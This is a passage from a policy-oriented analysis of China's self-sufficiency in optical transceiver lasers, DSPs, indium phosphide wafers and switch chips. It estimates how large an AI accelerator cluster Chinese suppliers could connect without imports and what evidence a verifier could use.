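Chinese firms have a much smaller share of the EML market. CIC's figures imply that Yuanjie earned about 375 million yuan from all fast lasers in 2025 and almost exactly the same amount from CW lasers alone, so it can have earned very little from fast EMLs. They also imply that the five foreign firms in the table sold at least about 95% of the fast EMLs on the open market.

In November 2026, Yuanjie was shipping 100G EMLs in volume, while customers were still testing its 200G version, according to 第一财经's *源杰科技：100G PAM4 EML产品已批量出货* (2026). The company gave no shipment figures, so "volume" could mean anything from tens of thousands to millions. Chinese module makers could use 100G EMLs in 400G and 800G modules. For a 1.6T module with eight lanes, they would need either 200G EMLs or CW lasers.

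EMLs may remain a weak point partly because Yuanjie is giving priority to CW lasers. It told investors that it would shift capacity towards them because demand is growing faster, 第一财经 reports. If American suppliers stopped selling to China, the government or customers might pay Yuanjie to make more EMLs instead, but its 200G EMLs would first have to pass customer testing.

### Accelink, Everbright, Shijia and Huawei

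Four other Chinese firms matter, though each leaves less evidence than Yuanjie:

- Accelink, the Wuhan module maker, produces some laser chips for its own modules.
- Everbright Photonics, in Suzhou, began with high-power industrial lasers and has moved into lasers for communications.
- Shijia Photons, in Henan province, makes lasers and other optical chips. 每日经济新闻 carried a headline in August 2026 that it was shipping products for co-packaged optics in small batches, a stage between samples and volume.
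- HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design company, develops lasers as well as processors.

According to CIC's figures, suppliers outside the table's six had 5.1% of the market for fast lasers in 2025, or about 440 million yuan. Everbright and Shijia are both in that group, so their combined sales of these lasers to other companies could not have exceeded that amount.

The limit is much less informative about Huawei. CIC lists an unnamed private company, founded in Guangdong province in 2004, that sold 570 million yuan of laser chips of all speeds in 2025. The description fits HiSilicon. The figure leaves out any lasers that Huawei used in its own equipment. Because Huawei supplies nearly all of China's scale-up optical links, its actual laser production could be several times larger.

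CIC values all laser chips produced in 2025 at $3.9 billion and open-market sales at about $2.7 billion, which means that companies kept about 30% of production by value for their own use. Foreign firms account for some of that, but Accelink and Huawei can also put their own lasers into modules without leaving a sales record for a verifier to find.

China's largest transceiver exporters, Innolight and Eoptolink, still buy CW lasers and EMLs from Lumentum, Coherent and Mitsubishi Electric, according to Counterpoint Research. American buyers are now reserving more of that supply. Nvidia invested $2 billion in each of Lumentum and Coherent, committed to buy billions of dollars of their products, and secured rights to future capacity, according to Wallstreetcn's *No. 1 Market Share, 100 Million Yuan Revenue* (2026). Chinese module makers therefore have a commercial reason to approve Chinese lasers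 even if no government restricts foreign ones.

### Indium phosphide and production equipment

Both laser types start with a wafer of indium phosphide, which suppliers slice from a large single crystal they have grown and then polish. Laser makers add the thin layers that produce light on top of the wafer, so a defect in it can spread into the laser. In 2026, wafer suppliers could not keep up with demand for modules, and suppliers in the United States and China began to expand.

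LEDinside reported on three Chinese projects that provide evidence of varying strength. Yunnan Germanium plans to expand its capacity by 300,000 wafers a year to 450,000, which implies that it can already make 150,000. It sells its wafers mainly for telephone networks and for low-end and mid-range transceivers. Vital Materials has begun a project to grow 40 tonnes of crystal a year, but the crystal must still be turned into polished wafers that laser makers will accept. Tianjin Kuanjing signed an agreement in June for a factory to make 6-inch wafers, which hold more lasers than smaller wafers and can lower the cost of each laser. It had a building by July, but that is not evidence of the wafers' quality.

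China is more likely to struggle with quality than quantity. If a CW laser occupies about 0.3 square millimetres, a 2-inch wafer can hold roughly 6,000. Even if nine in ten failed, the 2.4 million lasers for a 100,000-accelerator cluster would need only about 4,000 wafers, or less than 3% of Yunnan Germanium's existing capacity. A general shortage would raise prices for the whole industry, but a government could still set aside wafers for one project.

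Since February 2025, China has also required licences to export indium phosphide and trimethylindium, a chemical used to grow the laser's layers. The rule gives China influence over foreign laser makers, because one of the largest wafer suppliers, the American company AXT, manufactures in China. Licence delays reduced AXT's sales abroad in 2025. AXT plans to double its indium phosphide capacity by the end of 2027, while Coherent is expanding 6-inch wafer production in Texas, according to LEDinside. For these wafers, foreign buyers may be more exposed to Chinese restrictions than China is to foreign ones.

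Yuanjie still uses imported materials for high-quality chips and has suppliers in Europe and Japan, although its five largest suppliers in 2025 were all Chinese firms. That year it paid a Beijing materials producer 13.5 million yuan for wafers and a Shaanxi trading company 16.1 million yuan for wafers and components. The trading company's goods could have come from abroad.

Laser production also needs specialised machines. One type grows the crystal layers from hot gases, and another draws the laser's fine internal grating with an electron beam. The German company Aixtron is the leading supplier of crystal-growing machines for indium phosphide. A foreign machine can keep running for years after its sale, so a ban on new machines would slow expansion much more than it would reduce current production.

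### Why a DSP needs advanced manufacturing

By the time a signal reaches the transceiver, each symbol has blurred into its neighbours. The DSP measures the voltage, converts it to numbers and calculates the original symbols. It does the same in the opposite direction, for the signal that arrives as light. Extra check bits in the data let equipment along the link correct the remaining errors.

The calculation is simple, but the chip has to repeat it at a very high rate. A 1.6T module with eight 200G lanes handles about 850 billion symbols a second in each direction, and each symbol requires many multiplications. The chip also has to fit into a small module without overheating. The 2.4 million transceivers in Shainer's example of an AI data centre draw about 17 watts each on average.

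Smaller transistors use less energy for each calculation, so the fastest DSPs come from the most advanced chip factories. Marvell's first 1.6T DSP with 200G lanes, introduced in 2023, used a 5-nanometre (5 nm) process, a label for a generation of manufacturing technology. Marvell moved to 3 nm the following year. Broadcom's competing 1.6T DSP also uses 3 nm, and both companies rely on Taiwan's TSMC to make their chips.

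Counterpoint Research calls Marvell and Broadcom a duopoly and reports that Innolight and Eoptolink buy their high-speed DSPs from the two companies. Industry estimates usually put the pair's share of the high-end market above 90%. Innolight likewise says that its fastest electrical chips come mainly from foreign companies. These accounts of what transceiver makers buy are stronger evidence about China's self-sufficiency than a Chinese designer's announcement of a competing chip.

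### Chinese DSPs and the limits of Chinese chip factories

HiSilicon has designed DSPs for Huawei's long-distance optical equipment for years, and several mainland start-ups design them for data-centre modules. This meets the first requirement, that a Chinese design exists. Evidence of volume sales at 400G and 800G is weak. Huawei does not publish separate accounts for HiSilicon, and most of the start-ups are private and don't report sales by product. HiSilicon could be supplying many DSPs for Huawei's own systems without affecting the market figures. Large sales to Innolight or Eoptolink would be harder to reconcile with those companies' reliance on American chips. If TSMC makes a start-up's DSPs, TSMC could still report how many it shipped.

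Airoha, a Taiwanese company owned by the chip designer MediaTek, designs DSPs for optical modules. A mainland module maker that replaced Marvell's chips with Airoha's would depend less on the United States but would still import its DSPs.

SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer, would probably have to make any fully domestic 800G DSP. Export controls prevent it from buying the extreme-ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses to print the smallest features. It instead uses multiple exposures on older machines, which raises costs and the risk of defects. Even so, SMIC has made 7 nm processors for Huawei since 2023.

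A 7 nm process is sufficient for an 800G DSP, and the first such chips, which appeared in 2020, used it. A Chinese 7 nm version would consume more power than a current foreign one, but a state building a cluster for strategic reasons might accept that. A 1.6T DSP is harder to make because even Marvell's first version needed a 5 nm process.

DSPs would also compete with accelerators for SMIC's limited 7 nm production. DSP makers rarely publish chip sizes, so any estimate of the trade-off is rough. If each DSP takes up 50 to 100 square millimetres and each accelerator needs six, the DSPs for one accelerator would occupy 300 to 600 square millimetres of wafer. An accelerator with two chips of about 650 square millimetres each, roughly the size of those in Huawei's Ascend 910C, occupies about 1,300. SMIC would therefore give up the wafer space for one accelerator for every two to four that it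 connected with DSPs it made itself.

This probably overstates how much 7 nm production the DSPs would take up. A single defect can ruin a whole chip, so defects waste much less of the wafer when the chips are small, as DSPs are. Even so, China would have a strong reason to keep importing DSPs for as long as it could and save its own 7 nm production for accelerators, which are much harder to buy abroad.

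### What American rules restrict

The United States has no general ban on selling transceiver DSPs and lasers to China. In August 2026, Counterpoint Research described a continuing trade in both. The import ban that American regulators were then considering would restrict Chinese modules entering the United States but would not stop American chips going to China.

Huawei faces much tighter limits. In 2019 the US government put it on the Entity List, a register of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. In 2020 the US extended the restriction to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American equipment or software, and TSMC stopped supplying HiSilicon that September. Huawei therefore has the strongest reason of any Chinese company to develop its own DSPs or do without them.

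Other Chinese designers have more options. A January 2025 US rule required chip manufacturers to presume that advanced processors were restricted AI chips unless an exception applied. One exception covers chips with fewer than 30 billion transistors if an approved company has packaged them and confirmed the count. A DSP probably falls well below that limit, so a mainland start-up that is not on a restricted list may still be able to use TSMC. The paperwork would also create a record that could help a verifier.

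### Building a cluster without advanced DSPs

A cluster builder who could not get enough DSPs could use linear optics, slower modules or both.

Linear modules (LPO) have no DSP, so they avoid the shortage and use less power. But nothing in the module repairs the damage the circuit board does to the signal, so engineers have to match the chip, board and module closely and keep the links short. Modules from different suppliers may not work equally well in the same port. The chip at each end also needs powerful signal circuits, so part of the difficulty moves to the switch chip.

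Placing the optics closer to the switch chip makes it easier to omit the DSP, because the signal degrades less over a shorter electrical path. CIC puts that path at 150 to 250 millimetres for a pluggable module, 30 to 100 for near-packaged optics and less than 15 for co-packaged optics. Moving the optics closer also makes repairs harder, since a technician cannot simply pull out a failed module and plug in another.

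Chinese firms are already working on these designs. Eoptolink sells LPO modules, and Crealights has developed both LPO modules and a compromise design that keeps signal processing only on the sending side. The most important example is Huawei's CloudMatrix384 system, which SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 used 6,912 linear 400G modules to connect 384 accelerators, or 18 for each. A verifier who looked only for imports of advanced DSPs could miss such a system, even though it contains an unusually large number of transceivers.

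Slower modules work in almost any network but increase the number of parts. A builder can replace each 800G module with two 400G modules, so an order for 600,000 modules would become one for 1.2 million. If the lanes still run at 100G, the cluster needs more fibre but the same number of lasers. The builder could also keep the original number of modules and accept half the bandwidth. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on a 400G network, so slower links do not rule out serious training.

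Slower lanes reduce the need for advanced chip manufacturing but require more lasers and switches. The first 400G DSPs used eight 50G lanes and a 16 nm process, and SMIC can make chips of roughly that generation without using its 7 nm lines. Replacing an 800G link with modules of this kind would take 16 EMLs at each end instead of eight. It would also halve the useful capacity of a switch chip designed for 100G lanes, so the cluster would need more switches.

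The table shows the situation in late 2026. "Gap" means the difference between the Chinese product and the best one that a foreign company ships in volume. The last column rates the evidence for the Chinese product.

| Part | Best Chinese product in volume | Gap to the leader | Remaining foreign input | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW laser | Yuanjie, 70 and 100 mW | Small for pluggable modules; higher-power lasers still in development or testing | Crystal-growth machines and some materials | Strong: unit sales, revenue and large customers |
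| EML | Yuanjie, 100G per lane | About one generation: 200G still in customer testing | Same as for CW lasers | Moderate: the company reports volume shipments but gives no number |
| Silicon modulator chip | Crealights, for 400G and 800G modules | About one generation: 1.6T modules developed but not yet in volume | Chip-making machines | Fairly strong: sales to large Chinese cloud companies |
| Indium phosphide wafer | Yunnan Germanium, mainly for low-end and mid-range modules | Quality and wafer size; 6-inch production is still a project | Uncertain | Moderate for existing output, weak for planned factories |
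| DSP | None confirmed for 400G and above outside Huawei | Two manufacturing generations, from 7 nm to 3 nm, if made in China | TSMC's factories, or foreign machines at SMIC | Weak: designs exist, but volumes are unknown |
| Linear module without a DSP | Huawei's 400G modules | Shorter reach and closer matching of parts | Depends on the switch chip and laser | Moderate: an outside analysis of one system |

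## Testing self-sufficiency in switch chips

The fastest switch chip that a Chinese company is known to sell in volume handles 25.6 terabits per second (25.6T), a quarter of what the newest American chips handle. That is still enough for a large AI cluster, but the cluster needs more switches, more power and often more optical links. Most of the evidence comes from Huawei, which makes switch chips for its own systems, and Centec, a Suzhou company that sells them to other firms.

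The American chips are Broadcom's Tomahawk 6, which began shipping in 2025, and Cisco's Silicon One G300, announced in February 2026. Both handle 102.4 terabits per second, use a 3 nm process and have 512 lanes of 200 gigabits per second each, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Cisco’s Silicon One G300 as the dominant AI networking fabric*.

### Makers of switches and makers of chips

A Chinese-branded switch may contain a foreign chip. Centec's summary of its 2025 annual report (盛科通信, 2026) divides chip designers into two groups. Huawei and Cisco design chips mainly for the switches they sell themselves, while Broadcom, Marvell, Realtek and Centec sell theirs to other switch makers. Those switch makers usually avoid depending on a direct competitor for chips, so Huawei's chips do little to make the rest of the Chinese industry self-sufficient.

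The parent company of H3C, one of China's largest switch makers, said that H3C had delivered a 51.2T switch with co-packaged optics in volume in 2025, according to 钛媒体's *紫光股份：51.2T CPO硅光数据中心交换机2025年已实现批量交付部署*. The parent company did not say who made the chip. H3C almost certainly used a foreign one, because Centec had only a prototype at that capacity in mid-2026 and Huawei, as a rival, was an unlikely supplier. The parent company described a separate line of 800G switches, for customers such as government offices and banks, as using Chinese core chips, but made no such claim for the 51.2T model.

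A switch's total capacity can also mislead because engineers can build one large switch from several smaller chips, just as they build a network from several switches. Huawei's XH9330, launched in September 2025, has 128 ports at 800G, according to Converge Digest's *Huawei Launches Xinghe AI Fabric, 128×800GE Switch* (2025). Its total capacity of 102.4T matches that of the best American chips, but it could contain a single 102.4T chip, six 51.2T chips or twelve 25.6T chips. A verifier would have to open the switch or see Huawei's purchasing records to find out.

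### Centec

Centec designs Ethernet switch chips with capacities from 100 gigabits to 25.6 terabits per second. Its two highest-capacity chips, the 12.8T and 25.6T models in the Arctic family, support 800G ports. 唐 and 王 (2024) reported in *国产交换芯片龙头，产品迭代升级有望受益 AI 浪潮+国产替代趋势* that Centec planned to launch the 25.6T chip in 2024. But Centec was still introducing both chips to customers in July 2026, according to 中财网's *盛科通信订单暴增344% AI交换芯片龙头爆发在即* (2026).

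A stockbroker reported volume use of the chips before Centec did. In late August, 中财网's *盛科通信高端交换芯片放量 AI超节点加速落地* (2026) summarised a note in which the broker said the chips were already going into an Alibaba system in volume. On 1 September, Centec said only that customers had reached the "application stage", according to 东方财富网's *盛科通信：12.8T及25.6T高端交换芯片进入客户应用阶段 E781-64C交换机获进网许可* (2026). Centec first reported volume use on 3 November, according to 东方财富网's *盛科通信：12.8T/25.6T产品已在客户处进入量产应用阶段* (2026). The November statement is the best evidence that the 25.6T chip has passed customer approval, but it doesn't give the number of chips. Broadcom began shipping a 25.6T chip in December 2019, nearly seven years earlier.

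Centec's accounts support the claim of growth but don't show which chips caused it. In 2025 the company had revenue of 1.15 billion yuan, lost 150 million yuan, and spent 59% of its revenue on research. Revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 1.14 billion yuan, up 37% from the same period of 2025, according to Centec's share prospectus of November 2026. Switch chips brought in 560 million of the 671 million yuan in revenue for the first half of 2026, but Centec does not break that figure down by chip capacity.

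Large orders are also hard to interpret. In August 2026, Centec announced a contract worth more than 575 million yuan with CECport, a distributor controlled by one of Centec's main shareholders, according to 中财网's *盛科通信5.75亿大单落地 51.2T芯片与超节点双重爆发* (2026). A month earlier, Centec had raised its planned 2026 sales to China Electronics, the state-owned group behind that shareholder, from 600 million yuan to 2.2 billion. Centec's total revenue for nine months was only about half the new figure, so reaching it would take an exceptional fourth quarter. Because CECport is a distributor, the order also doesn't show who will install the chips. Some may not have left the warehouse, since Centec's inventory rose by 66% in the second quarter, to 552 million yuan, according to 中财网.

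Centec now lets some licensees buy its chips directly from the supplier and resell them, as long as they pay Centec a royalty. This would make its chips even harder to count. A royalty is only part of a chip's price, so a verifier who estimated the number of chips from Centec's revenue would miss many of those sold this way.

Centec is most clearly self-sufficient in chip design. Contractors make its wafers and package and test its chips. Any foreign contractors could report how many wafers or chips they handled.

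### Huawei and UnifiedBus

Huawei's largest confirmed use of its own switch chips is inside its AI systems. A conventional AI server uses one kind of link between processors and accelerators, another between accelerators, and Ethernet or InfiniBand to reach other servers. Huawei's UnifiedBus instead connects processors, accelerators and memory with a single protocol. An accelerator can read another accelerator's memory, even in a different rack, without a processor copying the data. This lets Huawei build a supernode, a group of dozens or hundreds of accelerators that works like one large machine.

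One such supernode, the CloudMatrix384, has 48 servers with seven UnifiedBus switch chips each. Another 112 chips in separate racks connect the servers, for a total of 448. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* reports that each of those 112 chips has 48 ports of 28 gigabytes per second, which works out to about 10.8T. In capacity, the chip is therefore closer to Centec's 12.8T model than to Centec's best.

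Huawei compensates by using many chips. It said in September 2025 that it had deployed more than 300 of these systems, which would contain more than 134,000 switch chips if each system was full-sized. This is stronger evidence of volume than any other Chinese firm has provided. Huawei has not disclosed which factory made the chips, but TSMC stopped supplying it in 2020, so a Chinese factory is the most likely source.

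UnifiedBus chips are not substitutes for Ethernet chips, and the capacity of Huawei's Ethernet chips is harder to establish because Huawei sells them only inside its own switches. TechInsights' *Huawei's Datacenter Chip Roadmap* (2026) describes how the company began publishing detailed roadmaps after years of secrecy. Its plans include a UnifiedBus system with 8,192 accelerators, due in late 2026. A roadmap helps a verifier know what to look for, but it is no better evidence of supply than the announcements of new lasers and DSPs.

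### ZTE and the cloud companies

ZTE, China's second-largest maker of telecoms equipment, also designs switch chips for its own products. In July 2026, it launched a supernode called OEX, and it has worked with Biren, MetaX and other Chinese accelerator makers on a related system, according to 智东西's *AI算力竞争进入系统时代！中兴OEX超节点发布，重新定义AI工厂底座* (2026). The launch shows that ZTE can connect accelerators from several suppliers, but not how large a switch chip it makes in volume.

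Alibaba and Tencent also design supernodes, but most of the evidence about their switch chips concerns purchases. *盛科通信高端芯片放量 AI算力网络加速国产替代* (2026), 中财网's summary of a broker's research, reports that a leading Chinese cloud company has adopted Centec's Arctic chips. The note about Alibaba's system suggests that this company is Alibaba.

| Company | Best switch chip confirmed in volume | Who uses it | Strength of evidence |
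|---|---|---|---|
| Centec | 25.6T Ethernet | Other switch makers and cloud companies | Moderate: a company statement and rising revenue, but no unit sales |
| Huawei | About 10.8T UnifiedBus; Ethernet capacity unconfirmed | Huawei's own systems | Strong for UnifiedBus, weak for Ethernet |
| ZTE | Capacity unconfirmed | ZTE's own systems | Weak |
| H3C | None of its own; its 51.2T switch almost certainly has a foreign chip | Not applicable | Moderate: inferred from the lack of a Chinese supplier |
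| Cloud companies | None confirmed | Not applicable | Weak |

### What Chinese buyers still import

Chinese buyers depend on Broadcom most for Ethernet chips of 51.2T and above, which no Chinese company is known to sell to other firms in volume. The consultancy CIC estimated that Broadcom had about 62% of the Chinese market for independently sold Ethernet switch chips in 2020, while Centec had less than 2%. Centec has grown a lot since then, but it still described the Chinese-made share of the industry as low in its 2025 report, and it said in its November prospectus that foreign companies dominate the global market for high-end chips.

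Chinese cloud companies may shift toward Chinese switch chips for commercial reasons. 中财网 reports that Broadcom's customers face longer waits and higher prices, which gives these companies a reason to approve Centec's chips even while they can still buy American ones.

Chinese buyers, including DeepSeek, also use Nvidia's InfiniBand switches. When Nvidia bought the InfiniBand maker Mellanox in 2020, China's competition regulator approved the deal on condition that Nvidia kept supplying Chinese customers. Nvidia's switch chips also reach China inside servers. A standard server with eight H100-generation GPUs contains four of these chips.

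Future demand for Chinese switch chips depends partly on which networking standard supernodes adopt. Soochow Securities' *超节点系列报告一* (2026) forecasts that Ethernet will become the main one. If it does, Centec could sell similar chips for use inside supernodes and between them. If each supplier keeps its own system, as Huawei has with UnifiedBus, a buyer's choice of accelerator will largely determine which switch chips it uses.

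### What a weaker chip costs

The cost of using a weaker chip follows from two formulas for a full-bandwidth fat tree. In both, *k* is the radix (ports per switch chip at the chosen speed) and *L* is the number of tiers:

- Maximum number of accelerators = 2 × (*k*/2)^*L*
- Switch chips per accelerator = (2*L* − 1)/*k*

The first formula can be derived one tier at a time, from the bottom up. A switch in the lowest tier uses half its ports to connect to accelerators, so it serves *k*/2 of them. Each further tier below the top one can join *k*/2 of the existing groups into a larger group, which multiplies the number of accelerators by *k*/2 again. Switches in the top tier have nothing above them, so they can use all *k* of their ports to connect downward. This multiplies the total by *k*, or twice *k*/2, which explains the 2 in the formula.

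The second formula comes from counting ports. In a full-bandwidth network, each tier receives one link per accelerator from below. A switch below the top tier uses half its *k* ports for these links, so each lower tier needs 2/*k* switches per accelerator. A top-tier switch uses all *k* ports for them, so the top tier needs 1/*k*. Together, the *L* − 1 lower tiers and the top tier need (2*L* − 1)/*k* switches per accelerator. For 65,536 accelerators, three tiers and 64-port chips, this gives DeepSeek's figure of 5,120 switches.

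Suppose a state wants to connect 100,000 accelerators, each with one 400G port. The table shows what it would need with each generation of chip, assuming that every link is optical. A network with *L* tiers then uses 2*L* transceivers per accelerator.

| Chip capacity | Ports at 400G (*k*) | Most accelerators in three tiers | Tiers needed | Switch chips | Transceivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102.4T | 256 | 4,194,304 | 3 | About 2,000 | 600,000 |
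| 51.2T | 128 | 524,288 | 3 | About 3,900 | 600,000 |
| 25.6T | 64 | 65,536 | 4 | About 10,900 | 800,000 |
| 12.8T | 32 | 8,192 | 4 | About 21,900 | 800,000 |

The largest proportional increase comes between 51.2T and 25.6T, where the number of chips needed almost triples. Halving the number of ports doubles the number of chips, and the fourth tier adds another 40%. Going from 25.6T to 12.8T only doubles the number, because four tiers are enough for either chip.

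The extra power is small compared with what the accelerators use. If a 51.2T chip draws 500 watts, a 25.6T chip 400 watts and a 400G transceiver 10 watts, the network built with Centec's best chip would use about 4.5 megawatts more than the 51.2T version. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs roughly 100 megawatts. Inferior domestic switch chips therefore raise the cost, power use and parts count of a large cluster, but they don't prevent a state from building one.

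A builder can also avoid the fourth tier. DeepSeek, whose V3 cluster used switches with the same capacity as Centec's best chip, divided its network into eight separate fat trees, one for each of the eight GPUs in a server. To reach a GPU on a different tree, data first crosses to another GPU in the same server over short, fast links. This layout would split 100,000 accelerators into eight groups of 12,500, each needing only three tiers. The builder would need about 7,800 switch chips instead of 10,900, and 600,000 transceivers instead of 800,000. It could need even fewer of both if it gave the upper tiers less capacity, since Liao and colleagues found that most traffic in the model they analysed stayed between nearby accelerators.

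These figures cover only the network between servers or supernodes. Links inside a supernode carry far more data, about 3.1 terabits per second for each accelerator in CloudMatrix384, nearly eight times the rate of a 400G port. The broker's research in 中财网 lists several Chinese supernodes, including Huawei's, with four to eight accelerators per switch, which would add 12,500 to 25,000 switches for 100,000 accelerators. Huawei describes its supernode as having more switch chips than accelerators, so the broker must be counting differently. At Huawei's ratio, 100,000 accelerators would need about 117,000 switch chips inside the supernodes alone.

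### Slower messages, more failures and younger software

Extra tiers make messages slower. With a fourth tier, a message between distant accelerators may pass through seven switches instead of five. DeepSeek's measurements in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* show that two additional switches added about 0.9 microseconds on InfiniBand and 2 on Ethernet. This hardly matters for large transfers, because 100 megabytes takes 2,000 microseconds to cross a 400G link. It matters more for the short, frequent messages that accelerators exchange when running some models. Congestion could add much longer delays.

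More parts also mean more failures. If 1% of transceivers failed each year, a four-tier network would lose about 22 a day, compared with 16 in a three-tier one. Operators of large clusters already have to work around failures at this rate. In parallel networks like those of Araujo and colleagues, a broken link reduces an accelerator's bandwidth but doesn't disconnect the accelerator. A hidden fault in a new chip design would be more serious because it could affect thousands of switches at once. Centec's customers had time to find such faults in the Arctic chips, since they spent more than a year designing products around them. But the chips have not yet run for long in large clusters.

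Software is a bigger weakness. A switch chip has to work with network cards, transceivers and other companies' switches, and it needs good methods for steering traffic around congestion. Cisco reports that its methods let a network carry 33% more traffic, but this result comes from a simulation, and the network used for comparison had no method for choosing good paths. Centec acknowledges in its prospectus that its range of compatible products and software is narrower than the foreign leaders', and it plans to spend 824 million yuan on interconnect software, hardware and protocols. Some Centec switches already run the open-source operating system SONiC, which gives the company software to build on. A state could make up for poor traffic management by building a larger network. If its switches carried a quarter less useful traffic than expected, it would need a third more of them, or about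 14,500 of the 25.6T chips.

### Late products and scarce factory space

Centec twice postponed projects funded by its 2023 share listing (杨, 2026, *募资超IPO一倍多！千亿盛科通信抛48亿元定增计划，此前有募投项目两度延期*). The projects are now complete, and the company wants to raise 4.8 billion yuan more, of which about 3.2 billion would pay for the next generation of switch chips. Given those delays, its 51.2T prototype may take years to reach customers in volume, by which time American companies will probably have moved beyond 102.4T. That would matter a great deal to a cloud company competing on price, but less to a state that only wanted a working cluster, because the 25.6T chip is already good enough.

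Supply could be a more serious problem. The United States put Centec on its Entity List in March 2023, and Centec warns investors that further measures could disrupt production and the design of new chips. A foreign factory might also need an American licence to make Centec's largest chips. The exception that Chinese DSP designers can use has a limit of 30 billion transistors, and Broadcom's first 25.6T chip had about 31 billion.

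If Centec had to move production to SMIC, its chips would compete with accelerators for scarce 7 nm capacity but would need little of it. Suppose each 25.6T chip occupied 800 square millimetres, close to the largest size a chip factory can print in one piece. The 10,900 chips in the four-tier network would then take up about 87 square millimetres per accelerator, less than 7% of the roughly 1,300 square millimetres in a two-chip accelerator like Huawei's. The 12.8T chips might not need the 7 nm lines at all, because Broadcom made its first chip of that capacity with a 16 nm process.

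Supernodes use much more chipmaking capacity. Huawei's design has 448 switch chips for 384 accelerators. If each switch chip occupied 300 square millimetres, they would take up about 350 square millimetres per accelerator, more than a quarter of the accelerator's own area. Unless Huawei can make the switch chips on older production lines, every supernode it builds reduces the number of accelerators that Chinese factories can produce.

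## Estimating how large a cluster China could connect without imports

A Chinese builder with a modest stock of foreign DSPs could probably connect about 100,000 accelerators within a year without importing more transceiver parts. Without that stock, a conventional network might reach only 10,000. The builder could avoid this limit by using linear modules, which have no DSP and which Huawei already uses in large numbers. Switch chips are harder to assess because Centec doesn't publish how many it sells.

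### The limiting part

A cluster needs all its parts at once, so the scarcest one limits its size. For each part, a verifier can estimate how many accelerators the available supply would connect:

*N* = (*d* × *Q* × *T* + *S*) / *n*

- *Q* is the number that factories in China make each year.
- *d* is the share of that output that the builder can divert.
- *T* is the building period in years.
- *S* is the stock already in China that the builder can use.
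- *n* is the number needed per accelerator.

The smallest *N* is the size of the largest cluster that the builder could connect without a new import. If the available lasers are enough for 200,000 accelerators but the DSPs are enough for only 50,000, the limit is 50,000.

A builder can use EMLs in some modules and CW lasers in others, so the verifier should add together the accelerators that each laser type could serve before finding which part supports the fewest. Links that use linear modules don't need DSPs, so DSP supply doesn't limit them.

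Output counts as domestic here even if the factory uses foreign machines, because those machines keep running after imports stop. But the factory uses up imported wafers and chemicals, so it needs enough in stock to last the building period.

### Why the average import share misleads

Governments and companies usually describe self-sufficiency as a percentage. Beijing, for example, wants Chinese suppliers to provide 45% of high-end 200G EMLs by 2028, according to Caixin Global's *China's AI Component Powerhouse Faces Geopolitical Reckoning* (2026). Such a percentage helps show how badly a foreign ban would hurt the whole industry, but it is a poor guide to whether Chinese suppliers could equip one hidden cluster, which needs a fixed number of parts regardless of the industry's size.

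The difference is largest for DSPs. Chinese-owned makers sell nearly two-thirds of the world's modules, including about 50 million fast ones a year at the early 2026 rate. If each fast module contained a DSP and China imported 99% of those DSPs, the other 1% would still be 500,000 chips, enough for 100,000 accelerators with five modules each.

Conversely, a high percentage can overstate how many accelerators China could connect. If the market for a chip were 100,000 units a year and Chinese factories supplied all of them, China would be fully self-sufficient in that chip, but a year's output would connect only 20,000 accelerators.

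Exports also inflate the import share. Most of the DSPs that China imports are exported again inside finished modules, so China could manage with far fewer if it supplied only its own clusters.

### What 100,000 accelerators need

This example assumes five modules per accelerator, midway between the numbers needed for two-tier and three-tier fat trees. With 800G modules, 100,000 accelerators need 500,000 modules and 500,000 DSPs. The modules need either 4 million EMLs, at eight per module, or 1 million CW lasers, at two per module. Some 800G designs use four CW lasers per module, which would require 2 million.

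These parts are cheap compared with the accelerators. At Frost & Sullivan's average 2025 price, the modules would cost about 1.4 billion yuan ($200 million). Bought separately, 4 million 100G EMLs would cost about $32 million, and 1 million of Yuanjie's CW lasers would cost about $3 million.

Huawei's CloudMatrix384 needs many more modules because it uses optical links within supernodes as well as between them. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) count 18 modules per accelerator in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, the SemiAnalysis study of the system, but their subtitle gives 14.

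Huawei's description accounts for the difference. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* reports that each of the 336 switch chips in the servers has 16 links to the central switch racks, which makes 5,376 links. Each link carries 224 gigabits per second, so two fill roughly one 400G module. With modules at both ends, the supernode needs 5,376 modules, or 14 per accelerator. That leaves 1,536 of the system's 6,912 modules, or four per accelerator, as in a two-tier network between supernodes.

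The ratio of 18 is therefore credible and gives 1.8 million modules for 100,000 accelerators. It may be slightly low for a cluster of that size, because a single two-tier network of 51.2T switches can connect only 8,192 accelerators at 400G. A third tier would raise the total to 2 million modules. If each module used two CW lasers, 1.8 million modules would need 3.6 million lasers but no DSPs.

### How many fast modules China buys

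The available estimates of Chinese demand are in money, so a verifier has to convert them into modules. Frost & Sullivan estimates that China bought 16.7 billion yuan of modules for AI in 2025 and forecasts 29 billion yuan for 2026. Its average 2025 prices are 1,321 yuan for a 400G module and 2,822 yuan for modules of 800G and above. The 2025 spending would have bought 12.6 million modules if all were 400G, or 5.9 million if all were 800G or above.

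A second method gives a figure within that range. China accounted for 23% of Frost & Sullivan's world total, and Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Surpasses $19B in 2025* (2026) counts just over 42 million modules of 400G and above shipped in 2025. China's share of those modules would be nearly 10 million. If the number grows in line with spending, it will reach about 17 million in 2026, with a plausible range of 10 to 22 million.

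Both methods could give a number that is too high or too low. Frost & Sullivan's figure includes 100G and 200G modules, so the number of faster modules would be smaller. Using Yole's count of world shipments, which is about 30% higher than Cignal AI's, would raise the estimate. The sales figures may also omit modules that Huawei builds into its own systems.

The 500,000 modules for the example cluster would be 2 to 5% of China's purchases in 2026. The 1.8 million modules for a cluster like Huawei's would be 8 to 18%, which would be harder to hide among ordinary orders. But Huawei could supply its own modules without placing any orders. It has deployed more than 300 CloudMatrix384 systems, which would contain about 2.1 million linear modules if every system were full-sized.

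### Comparing output with need

China's module assembly lines could easily meet the need. Chinese-owned makers produce about 50 million fast modules a year, including those made in Thailand and Taiwan. A cautious estimate of mainland production is 17 million a year, about as many as China buys.

CW lasers are also plentiful. Yuanjie sold 17.7 million data-centre lasers in 2025, nearly all of them CW. If its telecoms sales and average price stayed the same, its revenue for the first half of 2026 implies sales of another 37 million. If the average price doubled as customers chose more powerful lasers, the figure would be about 18 million, still more than in all of 2025. Demand is also moving towards these lasers. Lightwave reports that nearly all 1.6T modules now use silicon modulators, which need CW lasers.

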